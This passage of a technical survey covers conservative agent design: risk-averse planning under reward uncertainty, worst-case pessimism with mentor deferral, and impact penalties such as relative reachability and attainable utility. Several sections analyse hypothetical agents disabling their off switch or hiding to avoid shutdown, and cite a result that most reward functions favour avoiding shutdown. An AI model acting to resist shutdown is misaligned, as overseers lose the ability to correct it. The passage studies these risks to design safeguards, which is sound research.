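$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \kappa\,\mathbb{E}[X] + (1-\kappa)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X]$$

Brown and colleagues write the mixing number κ as λ, which is unrelated to the weight of an impact penalty. At κ = 1 the agent maximises the mean reward, and at κ = 0 it considers only the tail.

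Crossing the rug gains 0.4 or, with probability 0.02, loses 9.6. The worst 5% of cases consists of that 2% and another 3% in which the robot gains 0.4, so the CVaR is −3.6. A robot that considers only this tail takes the detour. If the probability of harm were 0.001, the CVaR would be 0.2 and the robot would cross. The break-even probability is 0.002 for this robot and 0.04 for one that uses the mean. Drawing more samples makes the estimate more accurate, but it doesn't systematically make the robot more cautious.

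For small worlds with known dynamics, BROIL reduces to a linear program. Brown and colleagues tested it on a factory machine that is expensive to repair but may do damage if left to age. Doing nothing is cheaper on average, but the chance of a very large loss grows as the machine ages. The agent that maximised mean reward never repaired the machine. The agent that considered only the worst 1% of cases always repaired it in the oldest of four states and sometimes in the two before that. Randomising can be the best plan under this criterion because it limits the agent's loss if either cost turns out to be unexpectedly high.

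The reference point also matters for CVaR. In another test by Brown and colleagues, a demonstrator walked only over white cells and avoided red ones. A fully cautious agent, which considered only the tail of its total reward, cut through a red cell because some sampled reward functions penalized white cells too and the route through red was shorter. When the researchers measured each reward relative to what the demonstrator would have earned, the fully cautious agent avoided red cells.

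Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) extended the method to continuous movement in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. They trained a simulated robot arm from ranked demonstrations that never entered one region of the table. The region's reward weight ranged from −1 to +1 across the posterior, with a mean that happened to be positive. An agent that maximised mean reward spent an average of 13.5 steps per episode in the region, while the risk-averse agent spent 1.7. Both reached the target about equally well, given the variation across three training runs.

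Caution can also improve performance on the task itself. In a litter-collecting test by Javed and colleagues, the demonstrations left it unclear whether the robot should pick up litter or just stay in the white area where the litter lay. The agent that maximised the mean reward collected 1.6 pieces, while the risk-averse agent collected 8.4, because staying in the white area scored badly under many candidate reward functions. The 8.4 figure comes from the best κ value they tried. Setting κ to zero made training unstable, and in a navigation task it gave a worse mean and a worse tail than κ = 0.2.

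More recent results suggest that the benefit depends on the posterior. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) compared mean and CVaR planning on 100 random gridworlds, scoring a random policy as 0 and the best policy for the true reward as 100. With a near-exact posterior, the two methods scored 75.4 and 75.8. Rewards were drawn from a normal distribution, so there were few rare disasters for caution to prevent. With their faster approximation, CVaR planning lowered the score from 70.8 to 66.9 and hardly improved the tail. With an older, badly overconfident approximation, it raised the score from −22.2 to 36.7. Risk aversion may therefore help most when the posterior is wrong, though it cannot be relied on to correct the errors.

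*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a risk measure anew at each step. This is a milder version of the per-step minimum, and it also tends to add up worst cases that cannot all be true together. If the two samples for X and Y are equally likely, averaging over the worse half at each step scores the route −10, while averaging over the worse half for the whole route scores it −4.

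### Pessimism about the whole environment

IRD represents uncertainty about what the designer wants but usually assumes that the workings of the world are known. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply worst-case planning to both. Their agent considers complete models of its environment, each of which predicts observations and rewards. It keeps the most probable models until they cover a chosen fraction f of the posterior, then maximises its worst-case expected reward across them. When f is closer to 1, the agent keeps more of the improbable models, which makes it more pessimistic.

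The agent also has a mentor who can choose actions for it. At each step it draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor act if this estimate is sufficiently above the agent's own worst-case value, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero.

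Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, and take a copy of the true environment in which reward drops to zero forever once E occurs. Until then, the copy and the original make identical predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. This is the same reason that training without lava says nothing about lava. If f is high enough, the agent keeps the copy among its models, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or defers. The probability that it never causes E before the mentor does is at least

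$$1 - \frac{1-f}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true environment and $c_E$ is the prior probability of the copy relative to it. If their product is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to cover all but one part in a hundred million of its posterior. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a period of mentor-led actions to raise the probability of the true model. They don't offer a practical algorithm for complex environments, and the guarantee requires the true environment to be among the agent's models.

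The theorem protects against unprecedented events rather than against low true reward. It helps prevent side effects that the mentor would avoid, without the designer having to describe them. But if the agent has often seen its mentor break vases, the theorem doesn't stop it from breaking another.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is similarly cautious without a worst-case rule. The agent maximises expected reward, but its prior allows for a reward as low as −L, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose it receives 0.9 per step and L is 1,000. A new scheme can add at most 0.1 per step, so the agent will reject it if the chance of −L is above about one in 10,000. The agent hands control to a mentor when its predicted value falls too low, and at random moments that become rarer over time. The caution comes from an unfavourable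 mean, as in one of the rug cases, and depends on the designer putting the large loss into the prior.

### Good things the agent has never seen

All these planners avoid unfamiliar things that turn out to be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold" as well as lava. If neither appeared in training, inference leaves the robot's beliefs about both the same as its prior, so no planning rule can distinguish them unless the prior does.

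In Bajgar and colleagues' experiment, the best policy for the true reward averaged −4.1 in the worst 10% of the posterior, compared with 62.1 for the policy that planned for that tail. The best policy crosses states that the demonstrations never covered, so it looks reckless to a cautious agent. Ebtekar and Cohen say that distinguishing opportunities from dangers in an unknown environment requires additional assumptions about it.

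One response is to adjust the agent's caution to the stakes. Brown and colleagues contrast a car that meets an unknown object in the road with a robot vacuum that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The vacuum can take more risks, but someone has to set its level of caution, and a single setting may not suit a robot that meets both trivial and dangerous novelties.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' reply is that the robot should use its posterior to ask the designer follow-up questions. That makes sense, since a wide posterior shows where an answer would help. But a pure worst-case planner may have no reason to ask. In the rug example, suppose asking lowers the reward by 0.1 and always produces a correct answer:

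| Rule, with a 0.02 probability of harm | Cross | Detour | Ask first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.2 | 0 | 0.292 | Ask |
| Worst case, if the sample includes the harm | −9.6 | 0 | −0.1 | Detour |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −3.6 | 0 | 0.14 | Ask |
| Maximum regret (lower is better) | 9.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Ask |

In the worst case, the rug is harmful, the answer confirms it, and the robot takes the detour after losing 0.1 by asking. A robot that plans only for this case therefore never asks. CVaR and minimax regret give some weight to the case in which the robot learns that the rug is harmless. A designer who uses a strict minimum has to supply a separate rule for asking, as Cohen and Hutter do with their mentor.

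*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines cautious planning with a fixed schedule of questions. The robot shows several reward functions and asks which works best in each of a set of small gridworlds, then updates its posterior. Liampas compared four planning rules. Subtracting the variance from the mean reward worked better than subtracting 100 times the variance, or taking the minimum reward at each step over 10 or 100 samples. The more pessimistic rules could keep the robot near its starting point, a problem known as blindness to success. Liampas also warns that a very large variance penalty could make a robot choose an action it knows to be harmful over a good one it is unsure about.

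The robot could also learn about new features as they appeared. It needed about 40 updates to reach the best performance when each new set of gridworlds added features, and at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. However, a program that knew the true reward supplied the answers, and a person would find it much harder to judge a reward function from its weights. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives theoretical support for asking a mentor only in unfamiliar situations. Under standard learning assumptions, its agent performs nearly as well as the mentor and gradually stops needing help, even when some mistakes are irreparable. The agent has to recognise unfamiliar situations, because it won't ask about a danger that looks like something it has seen before.

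## How impact penalties are defined and computed

An impact penalty has to be larger for breaking a vase than for moving a chair. Measures based on what the agent can still reach or achieve meet this requirement because a robot can put the chair back but can't mend the vase.

### Counting the states within reach

The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues starts from how quickly an agent can get from one state to another. If policy π takes $N_\pi(x;y)$ steps to get from state x to state y, the reachability of y from x is

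$$C(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

The reachability discount $\gamma_r$ is at most 1. When it is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. When it is 1, distance has no effect, and the reachability C is the highest probability the agent can achieve of ever reaching the state.

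The simplest measure, unreachability, is the difficulty of getting from the present state s to the baseline state b:

$$d_{UR}(s;b) = 1 - C(s;b)$$

The unreachability penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent can no longer return to the baseline state. Once the agent has broken one vase, breaking ninety-nine more does not increase the penalty.

Relative reachability covers every state in the world instead of the baseline alone:

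$$d_{RR}(s;b) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(C(b;x) - C(s;x),\, 0\big)$$

Here |S| is the number of states. Each term is the loss in reachability of one state x, or zero if x has become easier to reach.

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a world with two vases and four states: both vases intact, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. An agent that breaks the left vase can no longer reach the state with both intact or the state with only the right one broken, so the measure without discounting is 2/4. If the agent then breaks the right vase, it can no longer reach the state with only the left one broken, and the measure rises to 3/4.

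Breaking the second vase therefore adds less to the penalty than breaking the first. With n vases there are 2ⁿ combinations of broken and intact vases, and each breakage halves the number still within reach. The tenth broken vase adds about 0.001, although its owner would presumably mind just as much as the owner of the first. The relative reachability penalty grows with the damage, but not in proportion to it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback.

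### A crate in the way

The two measures differ most when the task requires something irreversible. Suppose a world has ten states, a crate blocks a robot's route to its goal, and the robot loses one point per step. The robot can push the crate into a corner and arrive in six steps, or push it aside and arrive in eight. The short path makes three states unreachable because the robot can't get the crate out of the corner. The longer path makes only the starting state unreachable, because the robot can push the crate back but then stands on the wrong side of it.

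If the penalty applies once, relative reachability subtracts 0.3λ from the return of the short path and 0.1λ from that of the long one. The robot chooses the long path when 0.2λ exceeds 2, so λ must be above 10. Unreachability subtracts λ from both, so no value of λ can change the robot's choice.

| Path | Steps | Relative reachability | Score at λ = 5 | Score at λ = 20 | Unreachability | Score at λ = 20 |
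|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crate into the corner | 6 | 0.3 | −7.5 | −12 | 1 | −26 |
| Crate pushed aside | 8 | 0.1 | −8.5 | −10 | 1 | −28 |

The baseline determines whether the robot is penalized only once. If the penalty compares each state with what would have happened if the robot had never acted, the robot is penalized again at every later step, so the same λ produces a larger total penalty in a long episode than in a short one.

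### Attainable utility

Reachability has a blind spot that Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge. A state one step away counts as easy to reach even if that step would be ruinously expensive. Turner and colleagues avoid this by measuring how well the agent could do at various goals. The designer supplies N auxiliary reward functions, and the agent estimates the best value it could attain under each one after taking action a, and after the no-op, written ∅. The penalty Δ adds up the differences:

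$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

The size of a Q-value depends on arbitrary choices about how large the auxiliary rewards are, so AUP divides the penalty by a scaling term, K:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{K(s)}\,\Delta(s,a), \qquad K(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

Suppose an agent has two auxiliary rewards. After the no-op, it could attain 10 under the first and 6 under the second. After some other action, it could attain 7 and 8. The penalty is 3 + 2 = 5 and the scale is 10 + 6 = 16, so the ratio is about 0.31. At λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, this subtracts about 0.21 from the reward for the action.

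Doubling every auxiliary reward doubles both the penalty and the scale, so the ratio stays the same. But adding a constant to every auxiliary reward changes the ratio, even though the agent would pursue each reward in the same way as before. With a discount factor of 0.996, an extra point per step adds 250 to every Q-value. The differences are still 3 and 2, but the scale rises from 16 to 516, so the ratio falls from about 0.31 to about 0.01. Worst-case planning is also sensitive to the zero point of a reward function. Turner and colleagues' alternative is to use the penalty for some mild action as the scale, which an added constant doesn't affect because it cancels when Q-values are subtracted.

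### What the measures have in common

Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability and attainable utility are both weighted sums of value differences:

$$d(s;b) = \sum_{x} w_x\, f\big(V_x(b) - V_x(s)\big)$$

Each x is a source of value, $V_x(s)$ is how much of it the agent can attain from state s, $w_x$ is a weight, and f converts a difference in $V_x$ into a penalty. Unreachability fits the same form if the only source of value is returning to the baseline.

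| Measure | Sources of value | Weight | Charge f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Reaching the baseline state | 1 | Losses |
| Relative reachability | Reaching each state | 1/\|S\| | Losses |
| Attainable utility | Each auxiliary reward | 1/N or 1/K | Losses and gains |

Relative reachability follows from attainable utility if the designer supplies one auxiliary reward for every state, worth 1 the first time the agent reaches that state and 0 otherwise. The agent's best attainable value for state x is then the discounted reachability of x, $\gamma^N$, where N is the number of steps to x. Averaging the changes in these values over all states and ignoring gains gives $d_{RR}$. If the agent could stay in a state and collect its reward repeatedly, the Q-values would be larger, so Turner and colleagues cap them at 1 when they simulate relative reachability.

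A designer can choose f independently of the sources, and so could penalize gains in reachability or ignore gains in attainable utility. Assumptions about the true reward enter through the choice of sources and weights.

Every value in the formula is a value for the agent. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. For example, a robot that locks someone out of a room and keeps the key loses almost nothing by any of these measures.

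### A reward for future tasks

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues derive a similar quantity from a story about why side effects matter. The designer will probably want the agent to do something else in the same place later, and a robot that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it. The agent therefore receives a bonus for being able to carry out an unknown next task:

$$r_{\text{future}}(s) = \lambda\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s)$$

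F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i, and $V_i(s)$ is the best value the agent could attain on it from s. Each task is to reach one goal state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ at every earlier step, because the method treats the discount factor γ as the probability that the current task continues. If the only possible future task is to return to the starting state, the formula becomes the reversibility bonus that fails once a robot has broken its first egg.

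An agent that maximises this bonus also has a reason to stop other people from using things up. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by having a second, imaginary agent start each future task from the baseline state. The real agent earns the bonus only when both have reached the goal. In a deterministic world, the value of task i becomes

$$V_i(s,b) = \min\big(V_i(s),\, V_i(b)\big)$$

If the goal is three steps from the agent and five from the baseline, and γ is 0.9, the agent gets credit for 0.59 instead of 0.73. It gains nothing from being better placed than the baseline. The shortfall from the baseline value is

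$$V_i(b) - \min\big(V_i(s), V_i(b)\big) = \max\big(V_i(b) - V_i(s),\, 0\big)$$

which is the term for one state in relative reachability. The agent's actions can't change $V_i(b)$, so maximising the bonus and minimising the penalty produce the same behaviour. The two methods come apart when the world is random, because the agent then has to wait for whichever of the two runs happens to be slower.

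### Charging for gains as well as losses

AUP penalizes an agent for becoming better able to pursue a goal. Turner and colleagues' reason concerns shutdown. Suppose the designers are about to switch the agent off, and doing nothing would let them. An agent that hides in the factory can still pursue every auxiliary goal, whereas an agent that is off can pursue none, so hiding raises attainable utility compared with the no-op. AUP penalizes that gain. A penalty on losses alone would not, and the agent would stay on to collect more of the proxy reward.

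How well an impact penalty works depends on the comparison used to compute it. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, γ is 0.996, and the agent has two steps in which it can disable its off switch. Disabling it now is worth 250 under this reward. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the best policy for this reward would disable the switch at the next step. The difference is only 1, so the agent receives almost no penalty for avoiding shutdown.

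To fix this, the agent uses a model of the world to simulate doing nothing for several steps after each of the two actions, and then compares the Q-values. The agent is still on in one branch and off in the other, so the difference is now 250. Turner and colleagues compare the Q-values at one later time step. Krakovna and colleagues take a discounted average of the differences over all later steps, which also counts damage that occurs after any fixed horizon.

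Penalizing gains can impede an agent whose job is to bring about a desirable change, as Krakovna and colleagues note in the 2018 paper. Suppose a robot has one chance to repair a lift, and that its total attainable utility is 60 with the lift broken and 100 with it working. Repairing the lift changes the total by 40, as much as breaking a working one would. AUP's scaling term makes the penalty larger for the repair (40/60, or 0.67) than for the breakage (40/100, or 0.4). The problem shrinks if the robot could repair the lift just as well one step later, because the value of doing nothing then already includes the later repair. The same property of optimal Q-values let the agent disable its off switch with little penalty.

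A designer who doesn't expect the agent to resist shutdown may reasonably prefer to penalize only losses. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) does this by comparing each action with the no-op and averaging the losses across several Q-functions.

### Learning the penalty and paying for it

An agent rarely knows its Q-values in advance. Turner and colleagues' simplest agent keeps one table of estimates for each auxiliary reward and one for $R_{AUP}$, and learns them together. At every step it does the following:

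1. It takes an action a in state s and observes the next state s′.
2. It updates every auxiliary table by the usual rule of Q-learning, in which α is the learning rate:

$$Q_{R_i}(s,a) \leftarrow Q_{R_i}(s,a) + \alpha\Big(R_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{R_i}(s',a') - Q_{R_i}(s,a)\Big)$$

3. It computes the penalty from the current tables and updates the table for $R_{AUP}$ by the same rule.

The early penalties are wrong because they are computed from auxiliary tables that the agent is still learning. The agent therefore acts at random for the first 4,000 of its 6,000 episodes. Turner and colleagues prove that, under the standard conditions for Q-learning, the auxiliary tables converge, and so do the penalty and the agent's own values. The agent can still cause damage before then. It learns how breaking a vase affects its options by breaking vases, so it needs a simulator or a separate method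 of safe exploration.

Storing Q-values in a table is impractical in a world with billions of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses neural networks instead and trains them in phases. The agent first acts at random for 100,000 steps, and an encoder network learns to compress its observations into a single number, which becomes the only auxiliary reward. The agent spends a million steps learning a Q-network for that reward, then freezes the network and trains on the penalised reward. This version of the penalty averages over the auxiliary rewards and drops the scaling term. One training run took 8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 6 for the same algorithm without a penalty.

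Exact relative reachability takes much more computation than AUP because it needs a value for every pair of states. A grid of 25 cells with ten breakable vases has 25,600 states and about 655 million pairs. AUP with 30 auxiliary rewards and five actions needs about 3.8 million table entries for the same world. Unreachability takes little computation if the baseline is always the starting state, because it only needs values for reaching that one state, but a moving baseline requires values for pairs of states again. The 2018 implementation of relative reachability assumed a deterministic world and used a perfect model to work out what the no-op would have done.

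The future-task method has the same difficulty, and its exact version ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. To reduce computation, Krakovna and colleagues estimate the bonus from ten sampled tasks and train one network to predict how easily the agent can get from a given starting state to a given goal. *All's Well That Ends Well* instead bases the penalty on a distance between states and proves that the total depends only on the agent's final impact, so a robot that moves a chair and later puts it back would receive no overall penalty.

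All these calculations assume that the agent knows which state it is in. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that this limits impact measures to fairly simple environments, because an agent in an open-ended world can't observe all of it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts AUP to partly hidden worlds by comparing expected auxiliary scores under the agent's beliefs before and after it acts. If an auxiliary score is 1 when the off switch works and 0 when it doesn't, an action that lowers the probability that the switch works from 0.9 to 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.3. Because the method scores states directly instead of estimating the best value attainable from them, it doesn't need to learn Q-functions, but it will miss a loss of future options unless one of the scores reflects it.

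### Choosing the penalty weight

The units of λ depend on those of the proxy reward and the impact measure. If a designer multiplies the proxy reward by ten, λ has to rise tenfold to leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, and a value that works with one impact measure is no guide to the right value for another.

In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on the hidden performance function. This is a fair way to compare penalties at their best, but a real designer can't use it, because anyone who could compute that function could give it to the agent as its reward.

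The 2020 paper sets λ using only the visible task, taking the highest value at which the agent still earns full reward. Suppose the robot in the crate example also gets 50 points for reaching its goal. With relative reachability, the long path is worth 42 − 0.1λ, so the robot keeps heading for the goal up to λ = 420. Of the eight values in the 2020 search, the rule would select 300, well above the 10 that saves the crate. With unreachability it would select 30, and the robot would still push the crate into the corner. Tuning λ wouldn't prevent this, because unreachability doesn't separate the two paths.

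Turner and colleagues propose starting with a cautious agent and lowering λ until it does something useful. The scaling term helps in choosing the starting value. In their gridworlds, reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty before scaling then equals the scaling term, so the final step is worth 1 − λ. An agent with λ above 1 therefore never finishes.

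Lowering λ gradually is safe only if the acceptable plan becomes attractive before the harmful one does. A plan that earns u and has impact I beats doing nothing when λ is below u/I. Suppose the acceptable plan earns 10 with an impact of 2, and a harmful plan earns 100 with an impact of 50. The acceptable plan becomes worthwhile once λ falls below 5, and the harmful one doesn't overtake it until λ falls below about 1.9. A designer who lowers λ in small steps will see the acceptable plan first and can stop there. But if the measure assigns the harmful plan an impact of only 15, that plan becomes worthwhile at about λ = 6.7, so the agent carries it out first. The method therefore needs a measure that assigns harmful plans a high impact relative to their reward, and the designer can't check that a measure does this just by watching an agent that does nothing.

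*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* raises the penalty weight λ steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. If λ starts too high, the agent learns to stand still to escape the penalty before it learns to do the task.

Nayebi avoids tuning the penalty weight λ by ranking the objectives. If the task reward always lies between −B and B, the agent can never gain more than 2B by choosing one outcome over another. Let c be the smallest penalty that any impact can incur. A weight above 2B/c then makes even the slightest impact outweigh any possible gain in task reward. With B = 1 and c = 0.01, λ has to exceed 200. However, this turns the penalty back into a ban, so the agent will not break eggs to make an omelette if breaking them incurs any penalty.

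*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes a formulation by Saisubramanian and colleagues that puts the task first. The agent reduces side effects as far as it can without giving up more than a fixed amount of task performance, called the slack. In the crate example, the agent needs a slack of at least two steps to choose the long path. Designers may find it easier to say how much delay they would tolerate than to choose λ, but the slack does not indicate whether the remaining damage is acceptable.

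*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* derives a penalty weight from the probability that the designer will correct the agent. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati raise the weight of an AUP-style penalty after observed losses and lower it after safe actions.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Recent work on language-model agents still subtracts a penalty from the reward, but usually replaces the general measure of impact with something more specific. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent's objective as the proxy reward minus a term for side effects, but implements it through constraints in ordinary language. The model lists three to five constraints for the task, such as leaving protected files alone, then generates and recombines candidate responses. An automatic judge scores the candidates for safety, and the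 system halts if all of them violate the constraints. In simulated tool-use tasks with GPT-4, now an old model, the rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 22.2% to 7.0%, and the helpfulness score fell from 7.57 to 7.28. The method protects only against harms that the model identifies in advance, though it may identify more than a designer would.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do one another favours outside the intended workflow, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. A penalty on favours that hurt the absent team cut the proportion of harmful favours from 43.9% to 24.1% in cases that the researchers had built as traps. It also reduced the overall rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%. Because this penalty targets a specific harm, it avoids the guesswork of a general measure, but it still reduced some of the help that people wanted. The researchers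 also tried an automatic check that told agents about errors their earlier edits had caused elsewhere. The results suggest that agents with this feedback can keep granting favours while finding safer ways to carry them out.

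## What theory says penalties assume about the true reward

An impact measure penalizes some changes more than others, so a designer who uses one assumes that certain changes will matter more. The future-task method makes this assumption explicit. It rewards the agent for staying able to carry out an unknown next task, and the designer has to specify how likely each task is.

### Equal odds for every goal

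In a world with two vases and nothing else, the uniform prior in Krakovna and colleagues' future-task method gives a 1/4 probability that the designer will want both vases intact and the same probability that the designer will want both smashed. With ten vases, the probability is 1/1,024 for wanting all of them intact and the same for wanting all of them smashed. Hardly anyone has preferences like these, but the prior still protects the vases because the robot can achieve any of the goals if it starts with every vase intact, but only one if they are all broken.

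The protection therefore comes mostly from the fact that a broken vase can't be repaired. Suppose there is one vase and only a 10% chance that anyone will want it intact. If distance doesn't matter, the robot can do the future task whether or not someone wants the vase intact, as long as it is still whole. Breaking the vase reduces the robot's future-task value by a tenth.

A uniform prior over states also depends on how the designer describes the world. Suppose a room contains a vase and a dial with 100 positions, which makes 200 states. Breaking the vase puts 100 of them out of reach, so relative reachability without discounting is 0.5. Jamming the dial puts 198 out of reach, so it is 0.99. If the designer had recorded the dial only as high or low, both accidents would have measured 0.5, even though the designer's wishes were the same.

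Unreachability corresponds to a much narrower prior, which puts all the probability on returning to the baseline state.

All these tasks give reward for reaching a state. Krakovna and colleagues expect such simple tasks to cover more complicated ones, since a robot that has spared each of two vases can also do a job that needs both. That seems right for preferences about the final outcome, but it doesn't work for preferences about what happens along the way, such as not splashing pedestrians who will soon be dry again. A reward function that penalizes splashing is outside the hypothesis space, so the method gives it no weight.

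### Why random rewards might protect the true one

AUP's standard version has a stranger prior, made up of 30 random auxiliary rewards that each give every state an independent number between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues argue that an agent's ability to achieve one goal is linked to its ability to achieve others that seem unrelated, rather than assuming that the true reward is among the 30. Someone who goes hiking, for example, will take longer to get to the airport. If attainable values rise and fall together across most reward functions, an agent that preserves them for random rewards will usually preserve them for the true one.

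Their evidence is that five random rewards were enough to prevent side effects in their gridworlds. They reason that if the attainable values of different rewards were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random rewards before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects".

A short calculation shows why so few random rewards can be enough. Suppose the robot can reach any state and stay there, except that it can't repair a broken vase. For every state with the vase intact, there is an otherwise identical state with it broken. A random reward is equally likely to be highest in a state with the vase intact as in one with it broken, so breaking the vase lowers the best attainable reward in half of all draws. With five random rewards, the chance that breaking the vase lowers the best attainable value of at least one is 31/32, or about 97%, however large the world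 is. The rewards need not be about vases, because each one assigns a number to every complete state of the world, including the condition of the vase.

The size of the loss depends on the world, though. The highest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1). Breaking the vase in a world of four states lowers the average best reward per step from 0.8 to 0.67. In a world of 200 states, it falls only from 0.995 to 0.990, because the robot still has plenty of other good states. So a few random rewards are usually enough to detect the damage, but the designer may need a larger λ for the penalty to have any effect.

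The link between rewards is also weaker than it looks, because it comes from shared options. In the doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) calls the earlier claim about correlated values speculation, but proves a related result that in a range of environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and avoids shutdown. This supports the idea that some states are useful for many purposes. It doesn't show that the true reward is typical of randomly drawn reward functions, since a designer's wishes are far from random.

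The auxiliary rewards and the true reward differ most clearly over shutdown, because nearly every auxiliary reward favours staying on even if the designer wants to switch the agent off. The auxiliary rewards are strongly correlated with each other, so attainable utility preservation (AUP) needs little computation, but this correlation is also why Turner and colleagues had to penalize gains in the agent's ability to earn those rewards.

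SafeLife provides some indirect evidence, since Turner and colleagues later used a single randomly generated reward there and the agent still avoided many side effects. This one success could reflect either a general correlation or a lucky match between that reward and the patterns SafeLife scores.

### The best policy before the reward is known

The future-task method has the agent finish a known task and then receive another. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, which is also a chapter of Turner's dissertation, instead considers an agent that doesn't yet know the true reward for what it is already doing. The paper models this as a "delayed specification" game between the agent and its designer. The agent knows the distribution from which the true reward R is drawn. At each time step it learns R with probability p, and from then on it follows the best policy for R. The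 problem is how the agent should act before it learns R.

Let $\bar R(s)$ be the mean reward in state s, and let $\bar V(s) = \mathbb{E}_R[V_R(s)]$ be the average attainable value, meaning the best value the agent could attain from s once it knew R, averaged over the possible reward functions. The agent is still ignorant at step i with probability $(1-p)^i$, and it learns R at exactly step t with probability $p(1-p)^{t-1}$. The expected return of a policy π that the agent follows until then is

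$$J(\pi) = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (1-p)^i\gamma^i\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\bar R(s_i)\big] + \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} p(1-p)^{t-1}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\bar V(s_t)\big]$$

Only the mean reward appears in the first sum, because an agent that has learned nothing can do no better than average. The second sum is what the agent can look forward to after it learns R. Both contain powers of (1 − p)γ, so they combine:

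$$J(\pi) = \bar R(s_0) + \frac{1}{1-p}\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \big((1-p)\gamma\big)^i\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[(1-p)\,\bar R(s_i) + p\,\bar V(s_i)\Big]$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The agent should therefore use a reward equal to (1 − p) times the mean reward plus p times the average attainable value, and discount the future by (1 − p)γ instead of γ. This is an ordinary decision problem, which is far easier to solve than a general one with hidden information.

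Suppose a robot stands in a corridor between two rooms whose doors lock behind it. The true reward R gives one point per step in just one of the rooms, which is equally likely to be the left or the right. With γ = 0.9, staying in the correct room forever is worth 10. If the robot enters a room now, it has a 50% chance of being locked in the wrong one, so its mean reward is 0.5 per step and its average attainable value is 5. If it waits in the corridor, it earns nothing there but can enter the correct room once it learns R, so its average attainable value is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

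To turn the combined reward into a penalty, divide it by 1 − p and subtract a baseline. Let $b_i$ be the average attainable value at step i if the agent had followed some baseline policy from the start, such as doing nothing. The agent then maximises

$$\bar R(s_i) - \lambda\big(b_i - \bar V(s_i)\big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

This has the usual form of an impact penalty, where λ is the odds that the agent learns the true reward at a given step.

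| Chance p of learning R per step | Average wait | λ | Combined reward in the corridor | Combined reward in a room | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.0101 | 0.09 | 0.545 | Enter a room |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 0.111 | 0.9 | 0.95 | Enter a room |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 1 | 4.5 | 2.75 | Wait |

The robot is indifferent at p = 1/9, where λ is 0.125. Keeping its options open is worthwhile only if it will learn what to do with them fairly soon.

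In the formula, p/(1 − p) goes to 0 as p does and grows without bound as p goes to 1, so an agent that expects to be corrected later should be less conservative. Turner writes the opposite in his commentary, that λ grows without bound as p goes to 0, and concludes that AUP becomes more conservative when the agent expects later correction. The correct limit also agrees with the theorem above the commentary in the dissertation, because at p = 0 the combined reward is the mean reward.

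The value of λ exaggerates how cautious the agent becomes when p is high, because the discount changes too. If an action permanently lowers average attainable value by 1, the total charge over time is

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T] = \frac{p\gamma}{1-(1-p)\gamma}$$

where T is the step at which the agent learns R. With γ = 0.9, the charge is 0.08 at p = 0.01, 0.47 at p = 0.1 and 0.82 at p = 0.5. It never exceeds 0.9, even though λ has no upper limit.

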